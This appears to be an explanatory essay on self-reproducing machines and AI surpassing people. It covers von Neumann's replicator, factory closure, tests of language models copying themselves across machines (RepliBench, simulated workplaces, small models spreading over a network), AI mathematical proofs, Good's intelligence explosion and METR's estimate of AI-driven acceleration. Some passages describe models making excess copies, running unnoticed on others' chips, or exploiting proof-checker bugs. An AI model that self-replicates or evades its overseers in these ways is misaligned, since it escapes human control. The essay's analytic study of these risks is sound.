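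Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys that sentence ends up writing the same sentence. The words in quotation marks supply both the instruction and the quotation.

Sceptics had also argued that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, since a factory makes cars but no number of cars will ever make a factory. Von Neumann's scheme answers this too. Write M for the constructor, copier and controller together, and suppose that the tape also describes some further machine D, perhaps a loom. Then

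M + f(M + D) builds (M + D) + f(M + D).

The offspring has everything its parent had, plus a loom. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that changing the description of D also changes D in the next generation. The offspring can pass on the altered tape, so natural selection can act on the change.

Biologists later found a similar arrangement in living cells. Ribosomes build proteins according to genetic instructions, as the constructor does. An enzyme called DNA polymerase copies the DNA without interpreting it, other molecules switch genes on and off, and the DNA itself is the tape. Von Neumann had worked out the double use of the description five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, by contrast, had suggested in 1944 that chromosomes were both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. The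 biologist Sydney Brenner discussed the difference in a Web of Stories interview segment titled "Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right".

To make the argument rigorous, von Neumann designed a replicator on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbours. The machine and its tape take up about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the 1950s. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) presented the first working version, slightly simplified.

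Von Neumann's scheme shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but leaves out most of what makes it difficult in practice. *From Idea to Reality* notes that he did not deal with fuel or energy, and that his machine could not repair itself. He also assumed that parts would be readily available. He pictured a physical version floating in a sea of components, where it would pick one up, check it, and throw it back if it was the wrong kind.

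### What a copy of a large model needs

For a language model, the internet is something like von Neumann's sea of parts, because people have already built the computers. The weights are a file that any computer can copy, but running the copy is harder. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion weights and can run only in data centres.

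At one byte per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 5,000 gigabytes. If a data-centre chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill 25 chips, which need fast connections to each other. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, running one copy costs roughly $75 an hour. In Andon Labs' trial of real businesses, Claude Fable 5.2 ran five, which took in a total of $698 in 77 hours. That would pay to run one copy for about nine hours, even if the businesses had no other expenses. A copy on stolen computing time would pay no rent, but it would have to go unnoticed by whoever was paying for the chips.

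The copy also needs upkeep, because it can stop running when passwords expire, machines break down or owners install updates.

### How models do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures some of these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power and money, getting a copy running, and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but had trouble starting copies and keeping access to the machines.

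A real attempt would have to get through every stage in turn without anyone noticing. A system with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). AISI also stresses that its tasks are simplified. In 2025 it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

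In tests, larger models have copied themselves much more often than small ones. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models in a simulated workplace where making copies could help with a job. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, never made one. Larger models from the same families, Qwen-2.5 with 72 billion weights and Llama-3.1 with 405 billion, did so in 100 and 80 per cent of runs respectively. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a rate of 40 per cent for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The two large models also made more than three copies in 100 and 40 per cent of runs, which *Dive into the Agent Matrix* counts as uncontrolled growth. The setting resembled a company's own computer system, with machines ready to use, so these results cover whether a model runs a copy of itself, not whether the copy could survive in the outside world.

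In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) score a system's ability to copy itself separately from its ability to persist. They count a system as replicating only if its copies also persist and can work on different computers. The models they tested faced serious obstacles to persistence, including difficulty keeping track of earlier context and making decisions as a group.

The most alarming results since then concern small models, which anyone can download and run without a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported two kinds of experiment at Anthropic. In the first, a small model ran slowly on a group of cheap television boxes. In the second, GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, spread to all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many individual steps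 but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They thought the resulting population might take days to double, far slower than Slammer, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no centre.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines had no passwords. The experiment therefore does not show that a model would try to spread without being told to, or that it could get into a protected machine. Neither experiment showed one model both spreading and running on the television boxes, since the model that could spread was larger than the one that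 ran on the boxes. But the simulation does show that a freely available model could get itself working on a series of new machines. Ordinary worms had long been able to copy themselves, but they could not work out how to use equipment their creators had not planned for.

### Closure

Software can copy itself onto existing computers, but a machine that reproduces its own hardware needs new parts, materials and energy. Engineers call the share of these that the machine supplies for itself its closure. If an automated factory can make 96 per cent of the mass of another factory like itself, it has to import the other 4 per cent. Each tonne of new machinery then uses 0.04 tonnes of imports, so one tonne of imports is enough for 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 tonnes of machinery.

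| Share made on site | Machinery for each tonne imported |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes |
| 100% | No limit from imports |

Freitas and Zachary (1981) cite studies in which space factories reached 90 to 96 per cent closure, though those factories were not meant to replicate. They call the parts that must still be imported "vitamin parts", because a system needs only small amounts of them but fails without them. Examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Measuring closure by mass therefore overstates how close a design is to reproducing itself. A workshop can cast a robot's frame but can't make its chips, and the frame weighs many times more than the chips.

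Filling a gap can also open new ones, because the machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose that a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part. The machines for making them add 900 new kinds, the machines for making those add 810, and so on, each round nine-tenths of the one before. The total is

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 kinds of part,

which is a lot but at least finite. If every new part required one or more further parts on average, the list would never end.

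Raw materials pose a similar problem. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a factory built from only 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil to get all the materials for each kilogram of machinery. One that used 84 elements, in the proportions of American industry, would need 2,984 kilograms. Either factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials from no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The last few per cent require far more soil than all the rest, so a designer would do well to use few elements or import the rare ones.

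The industrial economy as a whole already has complete closure, since its machines make all other machines. But it covers the planet and includes billions of people. Nobody knows how small an economy could be and still have complete closure.

### A factory on the Moon

NASA became interested in self-reproducing machines because of a calculation by a working group in 1979. The group imagined landing 100 tons of machinery on the Moon to make a million tons of solar cells. According to Freitas and Merkle, it found that an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, while one that first made more factories would take less than 20. NASA's head, Robert Frosch, said in a speech that September that the technology was already available and that development could take "a decade or so".

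The next summer NASA brought together 65 scientists, engineers and others at the University of Santa Clara in California. The organisers had meant to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but Frosch visited and insisted on it. Four members, including Freitas, designed a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into paving slabs, and dig up more soil for a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the extracted metals into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The team aimed for the seed to make its own weight in machinery every year.

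The growth figures need care. After one year for setting up, simple doubling would give 2⁹ = 512 seeds by the end of year ten, able to make about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary preferred a faster schedule, in which each new machine helps to build the next as soon as it is ready. The time to reach N seeds, in years, is then

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This gives more than a million tons a year after ten years and about 4 billion after 18, which they compared to the entire industrial output of humanity. But if the factory imported 4 per cent of its mass, it would need about 160 million tons of bearings, instruments and chips from Earth in year 18 alone. A factory without full closure can keep growing exponentially only if its imports grow exponentially too.

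The team proposed to start with a much easier demonstration. A computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from large finished pieces, such as circuit boards and whole joints. Later versions would use single chips, gears and motors, and eventually the arms would assemble the machines that make those parts. Frosch left when the government changed in 1981, and NASA never funded the plan.

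Researchers elsewhere have done versions of the easy stage. In 2005 a group at Cornell University built a small tower of four cubes that could assemble a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. People supplied the cubes, which already contained motors and processors. The RepRap project produced a 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. In 2008 its makers assembled a second printer from a set of printed parts, but they had to buy the motors and electronics.

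### Robots that build robots

In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc was planning a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", as Freitas and Zachary put it, with 100 people employed as supervisors. Fanuc built the plant, and in later decades parts of its factories could run unattended for weeks. In 2022 the Swiss company ABB opened a plant in Shanghai where robots help build robots. Humanoid robots may take over some of the fiddlier work. In 2025 two American companies, Figure and Apptronik, announced plans to use their humanoids on the production lines that make them.

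These plants are highly automated but have little closure. The robots machine, carry and assemble parts, while people design the products, repair the equipment and buy chips, bearings and magnets from hundreds of other firms. Even with no workers on the floor, a plant could not make its robots' processors.

Chip making shows the difference most clearly. In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines for a thousand or more steps over around three months, and few people need to enter the room. But the factory does not make the machines. The most advanced chips require a kind of lithography machine that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can supply. The machine prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, made by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Each machine has around 100,000 parts from suppliers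 around the world and weighs some 180 tonnes, more than NASA's whole seed.

A replicator could avoid much of this by using primitive chips, which are far easier to make. A factory that follows a fixed routine needs little computing power, but it would have little ability to cope with breakdowns and surprises. If it relied on a large language model to handle these, it would need the chips that are hardest to produce.

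### What each kind still needs

Copying a file has required no breakthrough for half a century, and models can already start copies of themselves when someone provides the machines. To keep those copies running, a model would have to make sound decisions for months while conditions changed and people tried to remove it. Steady improvement might be enough, since models' scores have risen without any single invention that explains the rise. Small models may be months away from sustaining copies if Zhou and Freeman's projection is right, though a model that succeeds in a simulation with no passwords could still fail on real networks. The largest models also need a data centre whose owner agrees to host them or fails to notice them, and better models will still need one unless developers also make them much smaller.

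Self-reproducing hardware is much further off. Bacteria reproduce themselves, so no law of nature prevents it, and the missing capabilities look more like engineering problems than breakthroughs. They include dexterous hands, automatic repair, and compact ways of making the chips, bearings and instruments that now come from thousands of specialised firms. But nobody has built even a small factory that makes most of its own machinery from raw materials, and more than four decades have passed since NASA's estimate of a "decade or so". Engineers will probably reach high closure first across a whole automated industry, with people still supplying what the machines can't make, and only much later in anything small enough to fit on a rocket.

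Computer worms were already copying themselves across the internet in 2000, though they were far less intelligent than a shopping bot. Dertouzos, who wrote as if reproduction were harder for a machine than intelligence, was therefore wrong about programs, but he has so far been right about physical machines.

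## Machines that surpass people

Joy feared that robots would outdo people as well as outnumber them. A machine might surpass people in at least four ways:

- It beats the best person at one task.
- It beats most people at most mental tasks.
- It beats a whole expert institution, such as a university department or a company's research staff, at that institution's work.
- It displaces people from control, so that they no longer decide what happens to themselves or to the machines.

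Machines have outperformed the best people at individual tasks for decades, including pocket calculators at long division and Deep Blue at chess. Superiority of this kind requires no further breakthroughs, and it isn't what worried Joy.

Whether a machine beats most people at most mental tasks depends on the tasks and the people. Most adults can't translate Finnish into Korean, write a working program or interpret a contract, so a model with middling skill at each already beats most people at a very long list of tasks. The leading systems have very probably passed most adults at short, self-contained tasks in text or code, but they have not passed people at their own jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. To meet that standard, models would have to be dependable over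 days and remember what they learn. Steady improvement may be enough, but if it isn't, the most likely missing breakthrough is continual learning.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers the best evidence on whether a machine can outdo an expert institution, because the profession keeps lists of the problems it has failed to solve, and a computer can check a proof. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

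ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the function encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis states that, apart from some easily located "trivial" zeros, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2.

This limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't exceed about 1.1 million, and a similar limit holds however far one counts.

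Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. By his own account, he began in an easier setting, then steered the search towards another where he might combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The work took months of exchanges. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

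What he published instead was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. Volunteers set to work at once. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after four checks:

1. The formal statement is the right one. Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
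2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The last check mattered more than it would have a few years earlier because, as Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's own checker. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had never seen one try without instructions to do so. He therefore wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

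On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### Fluids and optimisation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The best-known open question about them was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. (The official problem also accepts an example of breakdown in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.) OpenAI's internal model solved the problem in September 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a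 stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

Four days later OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems about linear programming, the mathematics of getting the best result within fixed limits, such as finding the cheapest mixture of feeds that gives cattle enough of every nutrient. The permissible mixtures form a many-sided solid, usually in far more than three dimensions, and if there is a cheapest mixture, at least one lies at a corner. Mathematicians had known methods that are efficient in theory since 1979, but those methods take more steps as the number of digits in the data grows. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints, and grows reasonably slowly with them.

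The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of such a solid. Lean has checked this disproof. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, called the problems these results settle the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Together, the results show that an efficient method exists. It can't work only by walking along the edges from corner to corner, as the popular simplex method does, because on some solids even the shortest walk is too long.

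### How much of an institution's work this is

Generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so in one sense Alpöge and Claude surpassed them all. It is less clear what Claude did alone. A specialist chose the direction, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Volunteers also spent years building Mathlib. According to Torres, Quanta's reporter Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's method with the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a machine can do without an expert's help.

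AI systems with a little human help have therefore surpassed the mathematical profession at proving some conjectures that mathematicians had already stated. But mathematicians also decide which questions deserve attention, explain why a result is true and train their successors. Kakaes expected them to accept the Riemann proof before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that extracting the ideas from 17 million lines would take years. A machine that replaced the profession would have to do this other work too, which would be harder to train for because no program can score how illuminating an explanation is. Nobody knows whether this work requires a new method or only better models.

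### A record that moved by three

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows a limit of a different kind. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as

y² = x³ − 2.

Number theorists look for rational solutions to y² = x³ − 2, in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, x = 129/100, y = 383/1,000, and similar constructions with lines yield infinitely many more. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others this way. This curve has rank 1. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

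Quanta Magazine (2026) reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The pace is impressive, since people had taken 18 years to get from 28 to 29. But the AI systems extended an existing method rather than finding a better one, and they left the main question open.

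The difficulty here is finding the curve at all, and a search gets little guidance from curves that nearly qualify. Checking an answer is simple, since a computer can confirm that the points lie on the curve and are independent. AI's failure to find a new technique in four months is weak evidence that it can't find one, since mathematicians had not replaced Elkies's approach in 20 years.

### Good's argument

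If machines can do research better than people, they might also improve themselves. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
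2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can. People designed it, so it can presumably design something better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

I. J. Good argued that machines more intelligent than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

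**Surpassing people at everything.** Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the results, so machines may far surpass people at writing proofs and programs while remaining mediocre at judging a business plan or a line of research. Good's argument supposes a machine that surpasses people at everything, and such a machine might then not exist for a long time. But the argument requires only a machine that excels at AI research. Much of that work is checkable, since anyone can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but it is much harder to check a decision about which of a thousand ideas deserves an expensive test.

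**Design as an intellectual activity.** Thinking is only part of AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers. One simple model, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the rate of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

Ten times as much labour with the same computers then gives only 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as much progress. If ideas and experiments could not replace each other at all, extra labour would soon add nothing. But better researchers waste fewer experiments, so a fixed stock of chips need not put a fixed limit on progress.

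Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may shrink. If the first successor were better by 10 points on some scale, and each later gain were half the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points. Or the improvements may stay the same size but take longer to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The intelligence explosion that I. J. Good called unquestionable therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers get better.

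### A model of the feedback

Suppose that the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and that each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then

12 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = 12 × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months,

as long as r is not exactly 1. If r = 0.8, the doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on. As n grows, 0.8ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months, however many doublings there are. If r = 1.1, every doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

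| Doublings | Ability compared with the start | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 40 months | 60 months | 73 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 54 months | 120 months | 191 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 59 months | 240 months | 687 months |

The value of r depends on how much each doubling speeds up research and how much more research the next doubling takes. Suppose each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much research, r is 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8. If it takes 1.65 times as much, r is 1.1. People who agree that AI will greatly speed up research can therefore disagree about an explosion, because they disagree about how fast the remaining problems get harder.

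No real process could fit infinitely many doublings into five years. The model leaves out the time it takes to train a system or build a data centre. If no doubling could take less than three months, growth in the case with r = 0.8 would stop accelerating after the seventh doubling, in about month 47. Ability would still grow 16-fold a year from then on. The model also treats r as constant, although research might speed up for a while and then run into a shortage of chips. It treats ability as a single quantity that can double, although machines are much better at some tasks than others. It also leaves out the possibility that people might decide to stop the process.

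### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In 2026, the evaluator METR looked for this feedback at Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

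The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI.

| Way of measuring | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

This estimate depends a good deal on Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could suggest one jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

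METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

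Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Losing the bottleneck details is serious because the finding that bears most directly on r is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment, although METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

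Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked out what a doubling would imply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If the runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is unchanged, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
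3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra calls her own number very uncertain, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the agreement between the two figures isn't strong confirmation. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A year of faster progress doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, because the pace could have risen once to a new steady rate.

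Tadepalli disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. With the exponents above, doubling progress would take about a 3.5-fold increase in labour alone, or a doubling of both labour and experiments. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since experiments are a separate use of chips. But his estimate relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and AI arguably deserves some credit for experiments that only became worth running because of it.

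Another possible cause is a change in training method. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models, in addition to a one-off jump when they appeared. But OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so the arrival of these models better explains the speed-up around that time than one that began a year later. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since February 2026, which suggests that whatever happened was not confined to Anthropic.

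### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's automation of research rather than growth in computing power.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current ones. Cotra thought the observed rate was already enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that even July's models had crossed the threshold,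 but agreed that their catastrophic risks were low.

Whether a company has observed an acceleration or only expects one matters less for safety policy than for evidence. The company should prepare for an acceleration it expects, but its expectation isn't a measurement. The main estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement could be above or below two.

### Who sets the pace

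Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that even rapid gains in AI's abilities would not transform society as quickly. They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can verify and on open-ended ones.

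Kapoor and his co-authors' argument that AI will spread slowly is persuasive for most of the economy. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic program still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes, retrain staff and change how patients move through the building. The argument is weaker for AI research, where the company that builds the tool also uses it and can change its own procedures within days. AI might therefore improve quickly inside a few laboratories while its effects elsewhere arrive slowly. Kapoor and his co-authors want to use the delay to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

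People still control the machines. They choose which models to train and where to run them, and Anthropic's managers, rather than its models, decided what METR could publish. To keep control against determined human opposition, machines would need to outplan the people trying to stop them. They would also need to run the power stations, mines and chip factories they depend on, which they are nowhere near being able to do.

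People could also give control to machines without any technical advance. Suppose a bank lets a program refuse loans and then dismisses everyone who knows how to review the program's decisions. The bank's managers may no longer be able to overrule the program in practice, even if it is no more intelligent than software from 2000.
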